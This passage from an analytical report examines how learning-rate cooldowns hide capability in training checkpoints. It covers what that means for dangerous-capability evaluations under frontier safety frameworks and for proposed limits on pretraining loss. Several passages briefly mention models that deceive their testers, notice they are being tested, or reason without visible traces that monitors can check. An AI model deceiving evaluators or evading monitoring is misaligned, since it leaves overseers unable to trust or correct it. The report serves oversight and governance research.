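Many studies can't run such branches, but they can report where each checkpoint sits in its schedule. To do so, they need to give the peak and final learning rates, warmup length, planned run length, batch size and any changes of data. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* lists its schedule, peak rate, warmup, batch size and random seed. For studies that use released checkpoints from several suites, the most useful addition would be the learning rate at each tested step and a mark on the plot wherever a cooldown or a new data mix begins.

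Such a plot should carry a caveat like the one in *ZEMA*, which warns that its mid-schedule results are not comparable with those of finished runs. The paper also mentions that the learning rates came from tests of only 2,000 steps and that perplexity was still improving when training ended.

A comparison between two algorithms can change during training even when they share a schedule. Halfway through *ZEMA*'s large-batch runs on simple stories, the new algorithm's perplexity was 0.032 lower than Adam's, a difference too large to attribute to the random seed. As the learning rate fell, the difference shrank to 0.011, which was indistinguishable from zero with three seeds.

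## Forecasting and testing capabilities before training ends

Developers test unfinished models partly to get early warning of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A cooldown gap can delay that warning, because a checkpoint may score below the threshold for stronger safeguards even though a short cooldown would raise it above.

### What the rules require during training

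The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign the Code to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, including during development. Developers choose when to run them and justify the choice, using dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. They must also carry out a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the EU's AI Act.

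The measures that set up these tests don't specify an interval or mention learning rates, so the size of the problem depends on what triggers a test. With a WSD schedule, a trigger based on compute will usually fall in the constant phase, when the cooldown gap is largest. A developer could instead base the trigger on the training stage and test just after the cooldown.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates what a complete set of testing triggers could look like in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The framework's hypothetical developer tests the model each time effective compute doubles, where effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The developer also tests after each phase of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and before giving the model new tools. METR doesn't recommend this set of triggers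 as a standard.

Anthropic has dropped its earlier numerical rules. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no interval for tests during training and doesn't mention learning rates. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and the riskier ones it uses internally. These reports would normally not cover a checkpoint that nobody is using yet. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law.

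According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic's older rule, set in October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment for every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months of improvements made after training. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold, on the grounds that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be. It replaced the buffer with a more general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change a model's results.

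A late warning could be especially harmful at OpenAI because its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, regardless of plans to release it. A test halfway through training that failed to detect that a model had reached the threshold would delay those safeguards, whereas a rule that applied only at release would leave time to test again. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessments may take place throughout a model's life, including during development.

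Google DeepMind's counterpart is its Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists version 3.0, dated September 2025. Like the others, the framework names capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers.

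That report warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, and that it is hard to extrapolate from early snapshots to final capabilities. Some developers have tried testing a checkpoint close to the final model, then using automatic measurements to confirm that the final model hasn't changed too much. The Frontier Model Forum describes these methods as "not yet reliable", so developers make conservative assumptions about later changes. It also advises comparing models at similar stages of development. Comparing a checkpoint from before the learning rate was lowered with last year's finished model would go against this advice and make the new model look safer than it is.

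### A missed alarm

In this invented example, a developer begins a full risk assessment once a model can solve 50 per cent of 200 hacking challenges.

| What the developer tests | Score | Reaches the alarm line of 50%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The checkpoint as saved | 47% | No |
| The end of a cooled branch | 52% | Yes |

The cooldown gap is 5 points. A margin of 3 points would have been enough to catch this checkpoint, but a raw score of 45 would also correspond to a cooled score of 50. The developer therefore needs to lower the line for raw scores by the whole gap, to 45, and then allow for two other sources of error:

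line for raw scores = 50 − cooldown gap − allowance for chance − expected rise before the next test

With 200 challenges, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so catching 95 per cent of such cases requires an allowance of about 6 points. If the score typically rises by 4 points between tests, the line drops to 50 − 5 − 6 − 4 = 35. Only 5 of the 15 points subtracted are due to the high learning rate, so a developer who tested cooled branches would still need to subtract the other 10.

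A threshold this low produces many early alarms. If the raw score rises 4 points per test, it will pass 35 two or three tests before it passes 45. To avoid unnecessary full assessments, developers could use the low threshold only to decide when to run a cooled branch, then start the full assessment if the cooled score is high enough.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the gap between scores before and after the learning rate is lowered for hacking or biology, so developers will find it hard to estimate. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the gap was tiny on cloze tests but several points on maths problems, so a developer who used the cloze figure would set almost no margin.

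Developers can also express a buffer in compute, as Anthropic did. The law that Tissue and colleagues fitted to a 594-million-parameter model gives a rough idea of how much of such a buffer the cooldown gap would use up. In the earlier example, a branch cooled from step 20,000 to step 22,000 reached a loss that the main run would reach only at about step 34,600, after 1.6 times as many steps. If the same 2,000-step cooldown starts at step 60,000, the main run would match the branch's loss only at about step 170,000, after 2.7 times as many steps. The factor grows because the loss falls more and more slowly at a constant learning rate, while the cooldown lowers it by about the same amount each time.

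If tests happen at every doubling of compute, the raw loss late in training could therefore lag behind the cooled loss by more than one testing interval. A sixfold compute buffer would cover a 2.7-fold lag and leave a factor of about 2.2 for everything else. These figures come from one small model and apply to loss. The lag is probably shorter for multiple-choice accuracy, because cooling raises accuracy by less than the fall in loss would suggest.

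### Does equal loss mean equal skill?

Loss is attractive for forecasting because it falls smoothly, while a skill can seem to appear suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that skills appear at particular values of the pretraining loss, across model sizes and intermediate checkpoints. If that holds for a dangerous skill, a developer can extrapolate the loss curve to estimate when the skill will appear. Some proposals would go further and limit how low the pretraining loss may go.

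The forecast works only if uncooled and cooled models with the same loss have the same capabilities. Suppose finished models acquire some skill at a loss of 2.40. In the hypothetical run from the start of this report, the cooled branch reached 2.40 at 440 billion tokens. The main run, still at its high learning rate, would not reach that loss before 800 billion.

If skill depends only on loss, the main run lacks the skill until then, and the cooldown makes it appear early. But if skill depends on how far the weights have moved along the river, the main run has the skill at about 440 billion tokens, when its raw loss is still 2.49. An alarm set at 2.40 would not go off for another 360 billion tokens, even though the model could already do the task.

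We can use the experiments of Yano and colleagues for a rough test. Their two cooled models had losses of 2.360 and 2.005. We can draw a straight line through the two models' scores to estimate how a cooled model would score at the loss of each uncooled model.

| Uncooled model | Loss | Accuracy of a cooled model with the same loss (estimate) | Actual accuracy | Accuracy of the same model after cooling |
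| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.431 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 2.119 | 64.3% | 66.3% | 67.1% |

Both uncooled models scored 1 to 2 points higher than their loss implied. Their accuracy would match the loss-based estimate if loss alone determined skill, and the accuracy after cooling if the high learning rate hid no skill. At both sizes, it lies about 70 per cent of the way from the estimate to the accuracy after cooling. The line used for the estimates is based on only two models, which also differ in size and training length, so the exact percentage means little. But Yano and colleagues' other cooled 8-billion-parameter models scored worse than the uncooled one despite having a lower loss, which also counts against the idea that equal loss means equal skill.

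A loss threshold taken from finished models will therefore tend to give late warnings when a developer applies it to raw losses, while one taken from uncooled checkpoints will tend to give false alarms on finished models.

These results cover multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank the right answer first. Performance on long tasks may follow the loss more closely, because small errors add up. A model with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right finishes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, while one with a 99.5 per cent chance finishes it 61 per cent of the time. A cooldown that slightly sharpened each prediction could therefore make a large difference to a long hacking task while barely changing a multiple-choice score, though this is speculation and has yet to be measured.

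### Fine-tuning checkpoints before testing them

A high learning rate is only one reason a checkpoint may do worse on a test than it could. A model that has only been through pretraining may have the relevant knowledge but not follow the instructions or the answer format. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can fix this.

*No Second Run* (2026) describes how the developers of 801-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token, tried this on a series of checkpoints. After a short warmup, they kept the learning rate constant at 0.0005 for the first 11.5 trillion tokens, so every checkpoint from that stretch was saved before the rate was lowered. They then fine-tuned copies of many checkpoints on the same 6.3 billion tokens of maths, science, code and instruction-following data. The scores before fine-tuning are averages over 22 benchmarks,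 and the scores after it are averages over a different set of 13.

| Training step | Tokens | Raw score | Score after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 123,000 | 4.1 trillion | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 159,000 | 5.3 trillion | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 210,000 | 7.0 trillion | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 243,000 | 8.1 trillion | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 270,000 | 9.1 trillion | 65.26 | 71.86 |
| 345,000 | 11.5 trillion | 65.21 | 72.93 |

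The first three checkpoints were fine-tuned for two passes over the data and the last three for one, so scores can be compared fairly only within each group. In both groups, the raw score hardly changed while the score after fine-tuning kept rising. Someone who looked only at the raw scores might have concluded that the model had stopped learning between 4 and 7 trillion tokens, and again after 9 trillion.

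The raw scores also ranked the checkpoints differently from the fine-tuned scores, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 13 earlier checkpoints but only 0.44 across 10 later ones. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once at a given setting, so small differences between neighbours may be due to chance. The overall rise in each group is more convincing because it continues over several checkpoints.

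A cooldown gap of constant size cannot explain these plateaus, because it would lower every raw score by the same amount and leave the upward slope visible. Either the gap on these benchmarks grew during training, or the raw tests did not measure some of what the model was learning. The experiment can't show which. Fine-tuning also usually ends at a low learning rate, so it may have had some of the same effect as a cooldown. To tell the two explanations apart, the developers would need to cool a branch from several checkpoints, then fine-tune the cooled and uncooled copies in the same way.

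Results from finished models also support fine-tuning before testing. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they tested every model as released and again after fine-tuning it on that benchmark's training examples. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models matched. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.52 to 0.76, with an increase in 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One question-answering benchmark's average correlation with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

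Zhang and colleagues also found that the perplexity of a base model (one with no instruction training) before fine-tuning predicted how well it would do afterwards. This supports using loss as an early indicator. However, perplexity is higher in a checkpoint saved before the learning rate is lowered, so a prediction based on finished models would probably underestimate how well that checkpoint would do after fine-tuning. The method also needs many training examples. The team used only benchmarks with at least 1,000, and a developer may not have, or want to create, that many for a dangerous skill.

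Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tune models that are still too weak to do a task and use the results to predict when stronger models will be able to do it without fine-tuning. A cooled branch gives a better measure of the current checkpoint's abilities, but it isn't enough on its own to forecast a skill that the cooled model still lacks.

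Fine-tuning can also show how much work would turn a checkpoint into a dangerous model. In *No Second Run*, the developers fit a line to the scores of a model as it sees more fine-tuning data:

score = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀)

where N is the amount of data, N₀ the amount at the first measurement, b the score at that point and k the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose b is 30, k is 10 and the alarm line is 50. Someone would need 100 times the initial amount of data to reach the line. If a cooldown first raised b to 34 and left k unchanged, 40 times would be enough. A modest cooldown gap could thus more than halve the data an attacker needs. The developers used this measure to compare different models, not checkpoints of one run, so whether cooling changes k is unknown.

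### The best score over several test formats

Another method requires no extra training. The developers of 801-30B-A3B also tested each checkpoint in every format available for a benchmark, such as with and without worked examples in the prompt, and kept the highest score. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the ranking of the formats changed during training. A developer who used only one format could have mistaken a change in how the model responds to that format for a change in its programming ability.

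Taking the highest of several scores adds an upward bias. If three formats each have a true score of 50 and their measured scores vary independently by about 2 points, the highest score will average 51.7. For early warning, overestimating is safer than underestimating, but the developer should set the alarm threshold using the same number of formats.

A cooled branch can miss a skill that the model would learn with a little training on it, as happened with maths when the OLMo 2 developers cooled their checkpoint on unchanged data. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can teach the model a new skill, so a good score may show only that the model could learn the skill easily, not that the checkpoint already had it. Trying several formats avoids this problem but finds only skills that the model can already display.

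Studies disagree on whether cooled or uncooled models do better after fine-tuning. To find the highest score a checkpoint can reach, a developer would therefore have to fine-tune both a cooled and an uncooled copy, trying several learning rates for each.

### Later training and tools

For many dangerous abilities, the cooldown gap may be small compared with the gains that come after pretraining. After the constant phase, 801-30B-A3B's developers extended its context length and lowered its learning rate to a tenth of the peak, so the finished base model was already largely cooled. After fine-tuning on 6.3 billion tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the amount used in pretraining, it improved much more than models do in most cooldowns.

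| Test | Finished base model | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 73.2% | 98.4% |
| HumanEval | 78.8% | 95.1% |
| GSM8K | 92.8% | 95.8% |

The developers also changed the test settings, for example by allowing longer answers, so fine-tuning doesn't explain the whole difference. Even so, the 25-point rise in maths is far larger than any average gain in the controlled comparisons of cooled and uncooled models.

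Abilities can also grow without new pretraining. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones, and it advises leaving room for such improvements. A margin that covered only the cooldown gap would not account for either source of improvement.

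In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for models above a certain level of capability. It had already treated its most advanced reinforcement learning runs as among its riskiest work because they can combine a capable model with access to tools and sensitive systems.

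This is a good argument against spending most of a safety budget on cooled branches. It is a weaker argument for ignoring the gap, because the conflicting fine-tuning results suggest that the size of the later gains may depend on the state of the checkpoint. The gap also matters more for some risks than for others. The Frontier Model Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources usually requires a widely available model. Developers can therefore test for it close to release, when the cooldown is over. But a model that acts on its own, deceives its testers or attracts skilled thieves can be dangerous during training. Someone who stole an uncooled checkpoint could lower the learning rate themselves with only a small fraction of the original compute.

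For those risks, a developer could test the model at the start and end of each planned cooldown. The EU Code already lets developers define trigger points by stage of development. Because the developer schedules the cooldown, it could strengthen security before the scores rise.

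## Pretraining loss as a public measure of progress

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their best models, partly because competitors could use them to judge the companies' progress. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both did so within two weeks, while debating whether loss could serve as a speed limit for AI. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

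Loss is appealing partly because compute has become a poor guide to capability. Laws in California and New York apply specifically to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Better training methods can achieve a lower loss with the same compute, so loss reflects improvements that a count of operations doesn't.

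OpenAI measured its models' losses on held-out text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. These losses correspond to perplexities between about 2.7 and 2.1, so the text is far more predictable than ordinary web pages.

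Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

On 2 December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the proposal qualified support. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They thought this would be good, but less good than some other ways of slowing down. They worried, among other things, that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. If a company then broke the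 limit, or everyone agreed to relax it, capabilities could catch up very quickly.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He was also the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper whose mid-schedule losses Hoffmann and colleagues later questioned. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Training choices, including how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end, can shift the reported loss without weakening the finished model. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

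### Which checkpoint did the company measure?

Readers can compare two published losses only if both developers state where the learning rate stood when they measured them. This information is easily left out. According to a note on Kaplan's chart, Anthropic measured Claude 1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a near-final checkpoint rather than the released one, but the caption doesn't specify whether Anthropic had already lowered the learning rate for those checkpoints.

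Checkpoints that could reasonably be called "near-final" can differ greatly in how much of the hill component remains. Suppose a developer lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 10 per cent of a run. The checkpoint with 10 per cent of the run left still has all of the hill component. By the time 1 per cent is left, the rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, so only about a tenth of the hill component should remain.

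The table gives some of Anthropic's losses, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Date | Loss | Measured on a near-final checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | No |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | No |

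As an illustration, if incomplete cooling made the three near-final figures too high by 0.005, the improvement from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would shrink from 0.016 to 0.011. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have a lower loss than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the chart shows no difference. The improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 3 Opus would stay at 0.018, because both figures would be too high by the same amount.

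The larger fall in 2026 doesn't depend on the near-final checkpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet isn't one of them, and its loss was 0.029 above Mythos Preview's. If Anthropic had almost finished lowering the learning rate for all three near-final checkpoints, the earlier part of the curve would be about right too.

### How much time a cooldown gap is worth

A gap of a few hundredths is about as large as the change in OpenAI's losses over several years. The table uses the slopes that Cotra and colleagues found to convert three hypothetical cooldown gaps into time. None of the gaps was measured on an OpenAI model.

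| Hypothetical cooldown gap | Time at 0.022 a year | Time at 0.156 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 5 months | 3 weeks |
| 0.03 | 16 months | 10 weeks |
| 0.05 | 27 months | 17 weeks |

A developer who compared an uncooled model with a cooled one could therefore see more than a year of progress that had not happened, or miss a year of real progress. This matters less now that the loss is falling faster, but the newest models also differ by small amounts. The unreleased OpenAI model's loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose cooldown lowers the loss by 0.03. If Astra was measured after its cooldown and the newer model before its own, the true difference would be 0.059, and the comparison would hide about half of it. If they were measured the other way round, the two models would be about equally good, and cooldown would account for the whole 0.029.

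If a developer measures every model at the same stage before lowering the learning rate, and lowering it would reduce each model's loss by about the same amount, the slope of the trend across models is right even though every loss is too high. But there is evidence that this reduction grows with model size, and OpenAI's models have varied a lot in size over the years, which is a reason for caution about the slope.

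A rough calculation suggests that a change in measuring point couldn't explain most of the acceleration. At 0.156 a year, the loss falls by about 0.117 in the nine months from February to November. If the loss at one end of that period were wrong by 0.03, the true fall would be between 0.087 and 0.147, or 0.116 to 0.196 a year, which is still 5 to 9 times the earlier slope. METR's own range for the acceleration is about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心, so an error of this kind would be comparable to the uncertainty already in the estimate.

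The gaps from earlier experiments don't show which row of the table is closest to the truth. Yano and colleagues measured gaps of 0.05 to 0.11, but on text where the models' losses were around 2 or higher. Nothing in the theory makes the gap proportional to the loss, so converting those gaps to percentages and applying them to OpenAI's figures may give the wrong answer. That method would give a gap of 2.9 to 5.4 per cent, or 0.026 to 0.049 at a loss of 0.90.

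The gap may well be smaller on code. Much of code is nearly certain given what comes before, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that has just appeared, and in the toy language of Wen and colleagues a cooldown did little for near-certain predictions. Formatting can also matter, as it did in Marin's longer cooldowns. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to measure the gap with their own models and test text.

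### Limits and the reading that counts

If developers share a limit on loss, it matters more whether they measure it before or after cooldown, because a small difference can decide whether a company may continue. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Suppose developers agreed to stop at 0.70, and one of them had a run at a constant learning rate with a raw loss of 0.72. That reading is within the limit, but a short cooldown would lower the loss by 0.03 to 0.69, which is past it.

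If the limit applied to the raw loss, this developer could keep training and hold a model that would cross the limit once the learning rate was lowered, a step that takes little compute. If it applied only to finished models, the run could continue for months at a high learning rate before the limit took effect. Either version would delay the response, as happens when developers test uncooled checkpoints for dangerous capabilities. The limit should therefore apply to the cooled loss, including during a run.

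According to 机器之心, Pachocki sees it as an advantage that developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, since that stage may carry its own risks. To benefit fully from measuring early, a developer needs to estimate the cooled loss before the main cooldown. Developers can do this with cooled branches, averaged checkpoints or fitted loss curves, but each method has errors that could matter near a limit. In *WSM*, for example, the averaged model's loss was 0.022 higher than the cooled loss.

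### Differences in text and tokeniser

Several other problems could distort a comparison more than the learning rate does. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are on different scales. Anthropic's are roughly a third of OpenAI's, which doesn't mean that its models are three times better at predicting text. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have losses of 0.761 and 0.243 on their companies' own tests, but they score 176.4 and 177.4 on the same index of capabilities.

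Changing the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can change the loss per token even when the text stays the same. Suppose one model divides a file into 10,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.91 per token, or 9,100 in total. A second model predicts the file equally well, so its total loss is also 9,100, but it divides the file into 9,500 tokens. Its loss per token is 9,100/9,500, or about 0.96. The difference of 0.05 comes entirely from the tokeniser and is larger than the 0.03 in the cooldown illustration.

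This might have affected OpenAI's chart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

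The choice of text is harder to correct for. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark because researchers often assumed that a model's perplexity on one kind of text would carry over to others. Paloma measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code. Toby Ord, a philosopher, raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's chart. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a steep fall in the loss on code could partly reflect that emphasis rather than a general improvement.

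In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to the main result, although individual datasets did not always agree so well. These findings support using a broad mix of text instead of one company's code, but Ivanov did not test whether the cooldown gap is equal across those texts.

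Don't Worry About the Vase also notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data. Larsen and colleagues are less worried about comparisons between companies, since a third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. A shared dataset would solve most of the problem of companies testing on different text, and reporting loss in bits per byte would solve the problem of different tokenisers. Neither would show whether one company had lowered the learning rate before measuring the loss and another had not.

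### Reinforcement learning changes capability but not the loss

The most serious objection to a limit on loss would remain even if every company measured its loss perfectly. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
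| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss fell by only 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, while the capability score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, but their scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

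Loss is still useful. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, so better pretraining can bring large gains too. But the same drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in score. METR's analysis found that the capabilities index had not accelerated as much as the loss did in 2026, 机器之心 reports.

To estimate how much progress would continue under a limit, Ivanov fitted a linear regression to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The regression predicted each model's capability score from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52 per cent of the progress (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued with no change in perplexity.

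On these figures, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would probably put more effort into everything else, so the fraction of progress that continued could be higher than 52 per cent.

Kaplan worries that this shift would also make models less safe. In Anthropic's automated alignment audits, where lower scores are better, the scores of four models with the same post-training ranged from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Lower loss carries a risk too, since OpenAI has found that models with lower losses can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes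 them harder to monitor. The evidence doesn't settle which risk is greater, but it shows that a limit on loss needs to be accompanied by measurements taken after reinforcement learning.

### What a reporting rule would specify

A useful rule would require reporting the raw loss, the loss after the learning rate has been lowered, and enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement. The entries below describe an invented model.

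| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Test text | Version 2 of a shared set of code and web text, written after the training data ended |
| Position in the run | 12 trillion tokens, before any reinforcement learning |
| Learning rate at the checkpoint | 100% of its peak |
| Raw loss | 0.305 bits per byte |
| Cooled loss | 0.293 bits per byte |
| Cooldown | Linear to zero over 200 billion further tokens |
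| Data during the cooldown | Unchanged pretraining mix |
| Relation to the released model | None yet; the main run is continuing |

The cooldown gap here is 0.012 bits per byte, which at 3.5 bytes per token equals 0.03 in the units of OpenAI's chart. Reporting the loss both before and after cooldown lets others compare models at the same stage. After a few models, it would also show whether the gap is stable.

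The rule should specify how complete the cooldown must be. Otherwise, a developer could comply with a short cooldown and still report a loss that is too high. Running cooldowns of two lengths from the same checkpoint would help reveal this, though part of any further drop in loss from the longer one would come from the extra training. The training data also need to stay the same during the cooldown, especially if the test text is mostly code and the developer might otherwise add code.

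Developers who average checkpoints would need to report how many they used, how far apart they were and how they weighted each one. They should also occasionally check the result against a real cooldown. For older models, where nobody can run a cooldown branch any more, the entry should give the learning rate at the measured checkpoint and leave the cooled loss blank. Anthropic could make such entries for its three near-final checkpoints if it still has the training records.

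A rule that sets a limit also needs a warning line for raw readings:

raw warning line = limit on cooled loss + largest plausible gap + expected fall before the next test

With a limit of 0.70, a gap of up to 0.04 and an expected fall of 0.01 between tests, the line would be 0.75. A developer that reached it would have to run a cooled branch, but wouldn't necessarily have broken the limit.

Someone other than the developer should check the figures. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki did not name an adjudicator, and they want technical auditors who can read the training code and datasets. Both companies have promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Those evaluators could confirm the learning rate from the training logs and repeat the cooldown from a saved checkpoint. They could also record capability scores after reinforcement learning, along with the tools and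 settings used. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding those scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.
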